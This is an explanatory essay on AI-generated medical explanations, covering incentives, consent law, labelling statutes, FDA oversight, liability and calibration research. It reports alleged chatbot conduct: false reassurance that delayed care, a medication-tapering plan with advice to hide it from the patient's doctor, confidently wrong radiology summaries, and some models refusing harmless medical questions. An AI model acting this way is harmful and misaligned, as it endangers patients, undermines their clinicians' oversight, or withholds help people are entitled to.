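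OpenAI's data policies are stricter for its health features than for ordinary chats. By default, the company does not train its main models on connected records or on conversations that use them, according to its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026). A limited number of staff and contractors may see the data to improve safety, unless the user opts out. The company says it does not sell the data, and it adds in *Health in ChatGPT* that it does not use connected records to target ads. A lab report pasted into an ordinary chat comes under the general privacy policy. These are mostly the company's own rules, because the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers bodies such as healthcare providers and insurers, as a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology explains in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026).

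Protecting patients' privacy can make it harder to train models to be honest. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, models became more honest when customers rated them after learning how the purchase had turned out. A company that doesn't train on health conversations can't easily learn from a man who returns eight months later with a diagnosis of bowel cancer. Many patients would still reasonably choose privacy.

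### Hospitals, insurers and drug makers

A hospital has to pay staff to answer the questions that an explanation raises. In an invented example, 1,000 patients get a mildly abnormal result each month, and 200 write to their doctor after reading an accurate explanation, but only 120 do after a softer one. At five minutes a message, the softer text saves nearly seven hours of work a month. If three of the 80 patients who would have written after the accurate explanation needed a repeat test, the hospital may not find out for a year, and a different department will probably deal with the consequences. A manager who tracks message volume would notice the saving immediately but might never learn of the harm.

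Satisfaction scores also encourage reassurance, because patients can be pleased with an explanation that leaves them too hopeful. Other interests favour alarm. A hospital that earns a fee for each scan gains when patients worry, and one that fears complaints about missed diagnoses will want more warnings. The balance probably differs between hospitals, and no published study seems to have tested whether any of these interests changes what an AI system writes to patients.

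An insurer saves money in the short run if reassurance about an illness leads a patient to decline an expensive test or treatment. A missed cancer costs far more later, but Americans often change insurers, so the company that saved on the scan may not be the one that pays for the chemotherapy. When a patient is near the end of life, the insurer could instead have a bad motive for telling him the blunt truth, because he may decline chemotherapy if he knows it can't cure him.

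Drug makers can sell more when an explanation leads readers to overestimate both the danger of a disease and what a drug can do about it. A disease awareness campaign, one of the categories that OpenAI may approve, can make readers worry about a disease without naming a product. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) counts payments from drug and device companies to doctors among the conflicts of interest that have raised US healthcare costs. Nothing comparable is known about explanations by AI systems. The experience with doctors does not prove that AI explanations have the same problem, but it is a good reason to ask who paid for a free tool that explains a diagnosis.

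### Why declaring an interest may not protect patients

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that readers can discount advice from someone who gains from one answer. Loewenstein and his colleagues tested this remedy with small prizes instead of medical decisions. People chose between two die-rolls with different sets of prizes. Roll A was worth more than twice as much as roll B on average, and about 92% of people in pilot tests preferred it. An adviser recommended one of the rolls, and some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the person they advised picked B.

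When these advisers recommended B without disclosing their interest, 52% of people followed the bad advice. When they had to disclose it in writing, 81% did. People who read the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less happy with their choice, but they felt more pressure to follow it. Some didn't want to seem unwilling to help the adviser once they knew about the interest. Rejecting the advice could also look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

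*The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found in six experiments that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can increase the pressure people feel to follow the advice. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from an outside source, when the adviser and the person advised didn't both know about it, when people could change their minds later, and when they could decide in private.

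In a medical version of the experiment, participants imagined being patients and listened to a recording of a doctor recommending one of two treatments. Some also heard the doctor say that he would earn money from it. Those participants trusted him less and were less inclined to see him again, but said they would feel more uncomfortable turning him down. Lower trust could make patients less likely to follow the recommendation, while discomfort could make them more likely to, so disclosure could have little overall effect on decisions and still damage the relationship.

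A patient who reads a chatbot's answer at home is alone and can usually change her mind, two of the conditions that reduced the extra pressure to comply. She is also less likely to worry about offending a chatbot than a doctor. The pressure is therefore probably a smaller problem with chatbots, though it could return when the explanation arrives in a message signed by her own oncologist.

Even with disclosure, readers don't know how much to discount an explanation. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it better. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high exaggerated more after disclosing this. The guessers didn't correct for it enough, so they ended up with less money than they would have without the disclosure. A notice that "this service is supported by advertising" is even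 harder to use, because the patient can't tell whether the ads make the explanation too gloomy, too cheerful or neither.

The other problem is that disclosing a commercial interest might make a company feel freer to act on it, although nobody has shown this for AI developers. Participants in a follow-up study judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came before it.

A second opinion from an unbiased adviser helped people only when they got both opinions at once, knew which one was biased and that the other was not, and could see that the biased advice was slanted. Patients comparing two chatbots will rarely meet all these conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues still think that people deserve to know about conflicts of interest, but warn against using disclosure as a substitute for removing the conflicts.

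### The duty to inform falls on doctors

For decades, courts have required doctors to inform patients. In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a teenager, had back surgery in Washington, D.C., without being told that it carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. When his mother asked whether the operation was serious, the surgeon, William Spence, said it was no more serious than any other. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day and was paralysed from the waist down within hours. Spence argued that mentioning such a risk could scare patients away from surgery they needed and harm them psychologically.

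In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding about treatment. The court rejected the idea that doctors alone should decide what to tell patients. It allowed an exception, often called therapeutic privilege, when disclosure would harm the patient so much that it became medically inadvisable, but not merely because the patient might refuse the treatment. Many US states have followed the decision, while many others still ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

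The UK Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because the baby usually isn't seriously harmed, and because she thought most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk also counts as material if the doctor should know that the particular patient would care about it.

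The judges in *Montgomery* added that the information must be comprehensible, and that a doctor does not meet the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information". A patient may choose not to hear about the risks. Under the therapeutic exception, a doctor may still withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but the court called the exception limited and said doctors should not abuse it. In both cases the exception permits a doctor to withhold information but not to tell a patient something false.

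These rules come close to making honest disclosure a legal duty, because they start from what the patient needs to know to make a decision. But they apply to a doctor who proposes a treatment. A chatbot that explains a scan isn't asking for consent, and the patient with the new lung nodule may read its explanation before any doctor has proposed a biopsy. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that a doctor must also explain the risks of declining a recommended test. That would cover a doctor who let the patient skip the biopsy without understanding why it mattered, but it probably wouldn't cover a company whose chatbot told her the follow-up was "just to be on the safe side".

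If a hospital's tool misleads a patient, the doctor who later asks for her consent must still make sure she is properly informed, which requires finding out what she believes. The therapeutic exception is also a poor fit for software, because it depends on a doctor's judgement of how a particular patient would react.

### Laws that require a label

Recent AI statutes mostly require suppliers to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, but do much less to ensure that the explanations are informative.

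California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout a continuing online chat. The law exempts messages about appointments and bills, and any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

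The exemption gives hospitals a reason to have a clinician check each message, which is useful if the check is careful. But the statute doesn't set a standard for the review, and a doctor who approves forty drafts between appointments may miss one that softens a finding. The patient would then get misleading reassurance under the name of someone she trusts, without the disclaimer the same text would need if no one had reviewed it. AB 3030 also doesn't apply when a patient asks a general chatbot at home.

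AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies to the developers of general chatbots. It prohibits AI systems and their advertising from using terms that imply that a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice, and it lets the licensing boards enforce this. AP's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026) notes that the California Medical Association backed the bill and that New York was considering similar legislation. A chatbot that called itself "Dr Lee" could break this law even if its explanation was accurate. The law would not stop a chatbot that openly called itself a computer program from giving bad advice, such as telling a man with bowel cancer to eat more meat.

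Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Developers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty covers a chat window in a patient portal. It probably doesn't cover a letter that an AI system drafts and a doctor sends, because the patient never interacts with the system. Developers must also mark AI-generated text in a way that machines can detect, though a 2026 amendment gave developers of systems already on the market a few more months. A separate duty to label published text on matters of public interest exempts text under human editorial control. None of these provisions requires an explanation to be accurate or complete.

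### How far the FDA regulates patient-facing software

Accuracy is closer to the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts certain software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's final guidance from January, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. One condition, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients can't meet that condition. The training company CITI Program calls decision support for patients and caregivers "generally device territory".

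A product that doesn't qualify for the exemption isn't automatically a device. The developer must also intend it for something like diagnosing or treating disease, and the agency judges intent largely by the developer's claims. OpenAI says its terms make clear that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor*. A tool that "helps you understand your results" is near the boundary of what counts as a device. Companies therefore have a reason to describe such tools as educational, even if patients use the answers to decide whether to see a doctor.

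In a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, the FDA suggests judging devices that use generative AI by how autonomously they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the range of autonomy, from purely informational outputs to prescribing medication. An explanation of a scan report would fall at the informational end. But an explanation that persuades somebody to do nothing can be as dangerous as a bad prescription, so a low autonomy rating could understate the risk.

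The agency seems aware of this. It notes that a long conversation can drift from informing patients to directing their actions, and that patients may not recognise a wrong output. It also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a patient-facing function less directive. It makes little difference in an answer such as "This is almost certainly a harmless cyst, but talk to your doctor," because the reassurance removes the reason to see a doctor. Possible tests include whether a device recognises urgent situations and explains uncertainty, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. Those tests would come much closer than any of the labelling laws to checking that a text informs patients.

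The paper is not yet binding and sets no current expectations (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments by the time the comment period closed on 19 October (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said that the goal is formal guidance (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). MedTech Dive reported that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use some AI, but none based on generative AI.

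### Who is liable when a patient waits too long

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He claims that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, advised him to stay at home and limit his movement when he had repeated dizzy spells. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it allegedly told him this was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism (a clot blocking blood flow in the lungs). His doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it. Reuters reports that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT at first advised him to see a professional but later stopped doing so.

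To win a negligence claim, he would have to show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused his injury. Causation could be hard to prove. According to Engadget, he says he told the chatbot that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, so OpenAI could argue that he ignored good advice from people who knew him. He could reply that the chatbot persuaded him to ignore it, since it allegedly answered that most people "simply don't understand." A jury might also divide the blame. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem.

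AP reports that courts also have yet to decide whether a federal law that protects internet companies from liability for their users' posts covers text that a chatbot writes. The company's position looks weaker than a social network's, because no other user wrote the sentence about the groin. Companies argue, however, that their chatbots only pass on information available elsewhere.

The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, brought a wrongful death suit against OpenAI in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their claim that GPT-4o designed a plan to take her off her seizure medication in about 25 days and told her not to mention it to her doctor. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models make refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm limit, while the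 guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. The family's case is unusual in relying on a company's published commitments. It could make developers more careful about their rules, or more reluctant to publish them. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since retired the model, but had not yet answered in court.

State officials have mostly pursued different complaints. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in May 2026 over "Emilie", a chatbot character that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave an investigator an invalid licence number, according to National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026). The company says it tells users to treat its characters as fiction. In June, Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT in a way that made people think it could diagnose illness, according to Mondaq's *Character Flaw*. Pennsylvania's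 case is about false credentials and Florida's is about marketing, so either state could win without a court deciding how accurate a medical explanation must be.

As of late 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot company is liable when misleading reassurance delays a patient's care. The patient has a more familiar legal claim when a hospital supplies the explanation. A doctor who sends an AI draft would probably be as liable for it as if he had written it, and a hospital might be liable for a tool that writes to patients unsupervised. The hospital could then try to recover any damages it paid from the developer, depending on their contract.

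Even a clear duty would leave some harmful reassurance without a remedy. Suppose a delay cuts a patient's chance of surviving cancer from 40% to 25%, and he dies. Under the traditional rule, his family must show that he would more likely than not have survived with prompt treatment, which they can't do because his chance was only 40%. Only some states allow compensation for the lost chance itself. A patient with incurable cancer who spent his last months on chemotherapy he would have refused has an even harder claim, because it is difficult to prove what he would have chosen or to put a price on the harm.

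### How liability for missed warnings rewards alarm

Patients who are falsely alarmed seldom have a case worth bringing. A woman might spend a weekend wrongly believing that she has advanced cancer, but American courts often refuse to compensate people for distress caused by carelessness if they had no physical injury. A supplier that thinks only of lawsuits will therefore worry far more about missed warnings than about false alarms.

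Suppose a system can either explain a symptom calmly or tell the user to go to an emergency department. Let $p$ be the chance of a dangerous illness, $L$ what a missed illness costs the company on average, and $a$ what an unnecessary warning costs it. The company does better by warning when

$$pL > (1-p)a, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{a}{a+L}$$

Suppose a missed illness costs the company \$100,000 on average, allowing for the many patients who never sue, and an unnecessary warning costs it \$1 in goodwill. The company then saves money on average by warning whenever the risk of illness is above about 1 in 100,000. For patients, if a missed illness does \$1,000,000 of harm and a needless emergency visit does \$2,000 of harm in bills, lost time and fear, a warning is worth giving only when the risk is above about 1 in 500.

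Any symptom with a risk between those two thresholds gets a warning that does more harm than good. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, sending 10,000 people to hospital would cost them about \$20 million and prevent \$1 million of harm. These figures are invented, and in practice many people would ignore the advice, but the thresholds differ because the company pays for missed warnings while patients pay for unnecessary hospital visits.

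If a system recommends urgent care for every headache, users may ignore the advice, and a person with a real emergency learns nothing from it. A standard disclaimer costs the supplier almost nothing, less even than such warnings, and may help in court. It also lets the supplier combine too much reassurance with too much caution, by pairing a comforting answer that keeps the user happy with small print that protects the company.

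Some remedies that plaintiffs want would raise the same difficulty. Winters has asked the court to make ChatGPT end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help. That might have spared him much suffering, but a cautious company would end conversations at slight signs of an emergency, cutting off many people who only wanted to understand a blood test. The Wan family's lawyers argue that prescription guidance should have been off-limits. A total ban would have blocked the alleged tapering plan, but it would also have stopped ChatGPT from explaining a dosing schedule written by a patient's own neurologist.

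These effects of liability are predicted from incentives, and no study appears to have measured them in AI explanations. The lawsuits so far allege too much reassurance, which suggests that the incentive to please users still outweighed the fear of liability, at least for GPT-4o. Removing liability would leave that incentive unopposed. But increasing liability only for missed warnings could produce systems that exaggerate minor symptoms, because a single missed emergency could be very expensive, and still soften a poor prognosis, because lawsuits over that are rare.

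## Stating uncertainty so that a patient reads it correctly

Patients need to know how likely it is that something is wrong to decide whether to call the clinic on Monday or wait a month. A supplier can put "talk to your doctor" under every explanation without giving them this information. Even when an explanation does state the likelihood, the patient can come away with the wrong idea of it for three reasons: the system's estimate may not match the evidence, the wording may misrepresent a sound estimate, or the patient may misread accurate wording.

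### What a negative test leaves open

Suppose a woman's symptoms make her doctor think there is a 20% chance that she has a certain disease, so he orders a test. The test has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it comes back positive in 80% of people who have the disease. It has 90% specificity, meaning that it comes back negative in 90% of people who don't. Hers is negative. For 1,000 women in her position, we would expect these results:

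| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Don't have the disease | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Of the 760 women with a negative test, 40 have the disease. This is a risk of about 5%, or 1 in 19:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.04}{0.76} \approx 0.053$$

"Your test was normal" is true, but it hides this risk. If her symptoms get worse, she may stay at home because she thinks the test ruled the disease out. A system could instead tell her:

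> Your test was negative, which is good news. It makes the disease much less likely but doesn't rule it out. Of 100 people with symptoms like yours and a negative test, about 5 have the disease and 95 don't. If your symptoms continue or get worse, tell your doctor.

The same test can also cause a false alarm. Of the 240 women who test positive, 80 are healthy, so "You have the disease" would be wrong for one in three.

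To calculate these numbers, a system needs the probability of disease before the test, which laboratory reports rarely include. If the doctor ordered the test as a routine check on someone with a 2% risk, a negative result leaves a risk of about 1 in 220. If the doctor thought the chance was 50%, the remaining risk is 18%. A chatbot given only the word "negative" can't tell these patients apart. Rather than make up a number, it should ask why the doctor ordered the test or explain that a negative result is less reassuring if the doctor strongly suspected the disease.

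### Uncertainty about the patient and uncertainty about the answer

The 5% describes the woman's situation. The system may also be unsure of its own answer, because it could have confused her test with a similar one or got the sensitivity wrong. These two uncertainties are separate, so a system can be almost certain that her risk is about 5% and very unsure what an abbreviation in her record means, even though the doctor who wrote it could easily explain it.

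A patient who is told "I'm 95% confident that you're fine" can't tell whether the doubt is about her health or about the AI's information, so she doesn't know whether she needs another test or a more reliable source. It would be clearer to say that about 5 in 100 people in her position have the disease, and that this figure assumes her doctor thought the chance was about 20% before the test.

### How to score a stated probability

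Calibration means that stated confidence matches frequency, so that 70% of the claims given 70% confidence are true. We can check it for a patient's risk, by seeing whether about 5% of the patients given a 5% risk had the disease. We can also check it for a system's confidence in its own reading, by seeing whether it correctly reads about 90% of the abbreviations it claims 90% confidence in. Both checks require many cases.

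Calibration alone isn't enough. A system that ignored the test and told all 1,000 women that their risk was 20% would be perfectly calibrated but useless to them.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures both calibration and how informative the forecasts are. If a forecaster reports probability $r$, the score is $(r-1)^2$ when the event happens and $r^2$ when it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose the forecaster really believes that the probability is $p$. The expected score is then

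$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = r^2 - 2pr + p = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster's report $r$ doesn't affect $p(1-p)$. The other term, $(r-p)^2$, is zero only when $r=p$, so reporting the true belief gives the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

Some scoring rules look reasonable but are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so this rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

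The term $p(1-p)$ rewards good evidence. Telling every woman 20% gives an average score of 0.16, whereas using the test to tell some of them 67% and the rest 5% lowers it to about 0.09.

The Brier score, though, barely penalizes false reassurance about small risks. If a system tells the women with negative tests that their risk is 0% when it is 5%, its average score gets worse by only 0.003, about the same as if it said 70% when the truth was 65%. But a patient who believes her risk is zero may ignore symptoms that she would report if she thought it was 5%, while hardly anyone would act differently at 70% than at 65%. A developer who relied on the average Brier score could therefore miss a lot of misleading reassurance.

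### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers usually test language models more crudely, giving one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this teaches models to guess. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing never scores worse on average. The researchers, most of them from OpenAI, found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

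"Why Language Models Hallucinate" asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, and told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their remedy is to tell the model in advance that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, because a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A model with confidence $p$ should then answer only when

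$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > t$$

A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 9 points at 90%. Suppose a model is 60% confident in its reading of an abbreviation in a patient's record. Under right-or-wrong grading, its expected score for answering is 0.6 points. With the 75% threshold, its expected score is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, so it does better to say that it doesn't know. If it were 80% confident, its expected score would be 0.2 points and it should answer.

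A confidence threshold works well for facts that the model either has learned or hasn't, but badly for the woman with the negative test. If the benchmark question is "Does she have the disease?", a model can give "no" a probability of about 95%. Even with a 90% threshold, its highest-scoring response is then a flat "No", which leaves out the remaining risk. A threshold discourages wild guesses, but it can reward the same overstatement that makes "your test was normal" misleading. For questions about a patient's future, the model should answer with a probability.

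The formula also penalizes all errors equally, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so missing a cancer counts no more than misnaming a vitamin. They consider it impractical to match each penalty to the real harm. The formula also assumes that declining to answer is harmless. A patient who asks about an alarming report and gets only "I don't know" may fear the worst. The answer "I can't tell from this report whether the spot is cancer, but the tissue sample will show that" expresses the same uncertainty and helps her much more.

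### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also build a scoring rule into training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, give both an answer and its confidence $q$ that the answer was right. They rewarded it with

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the usual point for being right, minus a Brier penalty.

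The model's best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true probability. If that probability is $p$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which increases with $p$. Giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence would avoid the penalty, but it would also earn no reward.

Not all proper scoring rules have this advantage. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on its penalty. With it, a model that is 50% sure of its best answer has an expected score of about $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ if it gives that answer and states its confidence honestly, but scores 0 if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

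Damani and colleagues measured the results with expected calibration error. They sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps. If a model claims 90% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right, its error is 0.20.

Ordinary right-or-wrong training gave a calibration error of 0.37 on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. Adding the Brier penalty reduced the error to 0.03 and left accuracy nearly the same, going from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six kinds of question that the model hadn't trained on, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. Unfamiliar cases are common in medicine, so a hospital couldn't assume that a model calibrated on one set of questions would be calibrated on its own patients.

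Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), much the same team, tried a medical version in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, on 25,000 short descriptions of patients and their symptoms. When it gave a single diagnosis, its calibration error was 0.34 after right-or-wrong training and 0.02 with the Brier penalty. They also trained versions that listed three diagnoses with a confidence for each. The top diagnosis was just as well calibrated (an error of 0.01) but was correct less often, in 43% of cases compared with 55% for the single-diagnosis model.

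Each case in the dataset had a list of plausible diagnoses, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was anywhere on the list. In one of their examples, the model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 40%. Under this scoring, that is the chance that tuberculosis belongs on the list, but a patient would almost certainly read it as the chance of having tuberculosis. So a well-calibrated number can still badly mislead someone who doesn't know what it refers to.

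The trained model also tended to make its confidences add up to 100%, even on hard trivia questions where all three answers were usually wrong. In a medical explanation, that could lead a patient to think that one of the listed illnesses must be the cause.

Other researchers are refining the idea. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trains a model to state an accurate confidence in an answer it has already given, and *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this to the confidence the model expresses while it reasons. All of these methods score the number the model states. A developer could also score the belief the reader ends up with.

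### How models handle uncertainty in medical tests

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 invented patients from a medical reference manual. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all of which now have successors. The researchers revealed each case in stages, and at each stage asked what might be wrong, which tests to order, what the final diagnosis was and how to treat it. Clinicians keep track of uncertainty in the list of what might be wrong, which they call the differential diagnosis.

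When asked for a list of possible diagnoses, models failed to give a fully correct one more than 80% of the time. When given all the information, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers work. The researchers conclude that models settle on a single answer too early.

The 80% figure probably overstates the problem, because a list failed if it left out even one correct diagnosis or included even one wrong one. On average accuracy, which seems to have allowed partial credit, the gap between the lists and the final diagnoses was about 21 percentage points. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off. They didn't ask the models how likely each diagnosis was, so the study shows that the models can miss possibilities, but not whether they are overconfident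 about the ones they name.

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 radiology reports from a Boston hospital. GPT-4o mini, Grok and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all 12,000 answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of the grades.

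The answers were right and complete 98.1% of the time on questions about what a term meant, but only 82.3% of the time on questions the researchers classed as about diagnostic confidence. About 1% of answers had serious errors. The study reports 131 of these errors in one place and 146 in another. On the larger count, 88% came with a confidence of 8 or more.

The models gave high confidence scores to nearly all their answers, so their high scores on serious errors don't show that they were especially confident when badly wrong. Grok rated its confidence at 10 out of 10 for 69% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at 9 for 84%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be a partial exception. The study's error rates imply that it gave a score of 8 or more to roughly 97% of all its answers but to only 16 of its 26 serious errors, so a low score from Claude may have been a useful warning. This evidence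 is weak because there were few errors and the counts conflict. For all three models, the correlation between confidence and quality was close to zero.

Some of the errors clearly gave misleading reassurance. When asked for a simple summary, GPT-4o mini wrote that there were "no serious fractures detected", although the patient had four broken ribs and a dislocated hip. Two of the three radiologists who checked this answer first gave it full marks, then changed their minds after reading the grading model's reasons. This suggests that even experts can miss misleading reassurance in a fluent text.

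Grok also raised a false alarm when it was told that a patient was 87. The question mentioned a fractured fourth rib, but the radiologist had concluded only that nothing relevant had changed since the last image. Grok accepted the fracture and explained how long such injuries take to heal. Without the patient's details, it correctly answered that the report didn't confirm a fracture.

The study measured the scores that models gave their own answers, not how confident the text sounded to a reader. A model can write "this may be a cyst" and rate that answer 9 out of 10, because "may be" is the correct reading of the report. Self-ratings are therefore a poor measure of how misleading an explanation is, and hospitals should probably not show them to patients.

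Models can also say that they don't know. In Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), *CLINIC*, researchers tested 13 models on medical questions in 15 languages and told them not to answer if they were unsure. They then measured how often each model abstained instead of giving a wrong answer. A model that abstained every time would get a perfect score, so it helps to compare this with a separate test in which models could refuse harmless questions that contained frightening words, such as how to "kill cancer cells". These are some of the averages for Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali:

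| Model | Abstained instead of answering wrongly | Refused harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| UltraMedical | 40.0% | 0.4% |

The two Gemini models were cautious in both tests, but DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA abstained nearly as often without refusing any harmless questions. This suggests that a model can learn to hold back when it doesn't know the answer without becoming unhelpful, though the comparison is loose because refusing a question over an alarming word is different from admitting ignorance. UltraMedical and two other models with special medical training abstained only 40 to 42% of the time, so more medical training evidently doesn't guarantee more caution.

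For some models, the abstention rate depended heavily on the language. Phi-4 mini, a small model from Microsoft, abstained 90.7% of the time in these three languages but only 24.5% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. A family that reads Somali could therefore get confident errors from a model that seemed careful when tested in other languages.

Sometimes a system can reduce its uncertainty by asking a question. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework that encourages models to hedge and to ask for missing context. With BODHI, one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question rose from under 8% to 97%, and another's rose from zero to about 74%. Researchers designed it for conversations with clinicians and have tested it only on written cases. It would still suit the woman with the negative test, since a system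 could ask her why her doctor ordered the test.

### What readers make of "rare" and "likely"

An AI system that has the right probability still has to choose how to express it. Words are easy to read but vague. Medicine leaflets in the European Union use "common" for side effects that affect between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, and "rare" for those that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Few patients know these definitions, and someone who thinks a rare event happens to a few people in every hundred will greatly overestimate the danger. The UN's climate panel uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, but David Budescu and colleagues found that the public generally read the panel's phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended.

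People also use these words differently depending on how serious the outcome is. A doctor might call a 5% chance of a headache low and a 5% chance of dying in surgery high. If a radiologist writes that a spot is "unlikely to be malignant", one patient may decide that it can't be cancer and another may notice only the word "malignant".

Numbers remove some of this vagueness, but readers still need to know what each number refers to. A patient could read "a 20% chance of nausea" to mean that one patient in five feels sick, or that every patient feels sick one day in five. "Of 100 people who take this drug, about 20 feel sick at some point" avoids this ambiguity.

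Percentages are especially confusing in explanations of test results. Suppose a system tells the woman that 20% of people like her have the disease, and that the test detects 80% of cases and gives a false positive in 10% of healthy people. These percentages refer to three different groups, and readers often mistake the 80% for the chance that someone with a positive test is ill. Natural frequencies avoid this by counting people from one starting group, like the 1,000 women in the table. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in the 1990s that people interpret test results correctly much more often from natural frequencies than from percentages.

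An AI system can do the arithmetic itself, so the patient may only need the result. For a single risk, "5%" and "5 in 100" contain the same information, so the choice between them matters less. Keeping the same denominator throughout does help. Someone comparing "1 in 19" with "1 in 220" has to remember that the bigger number means the smaller risk, while "5 in 100" and "less than 1 in 100" are easy to compare. Giving both sides, as in "5 have the disease and 95 don't", also makes it harder for a hopeful or frightened reader to notice only one.

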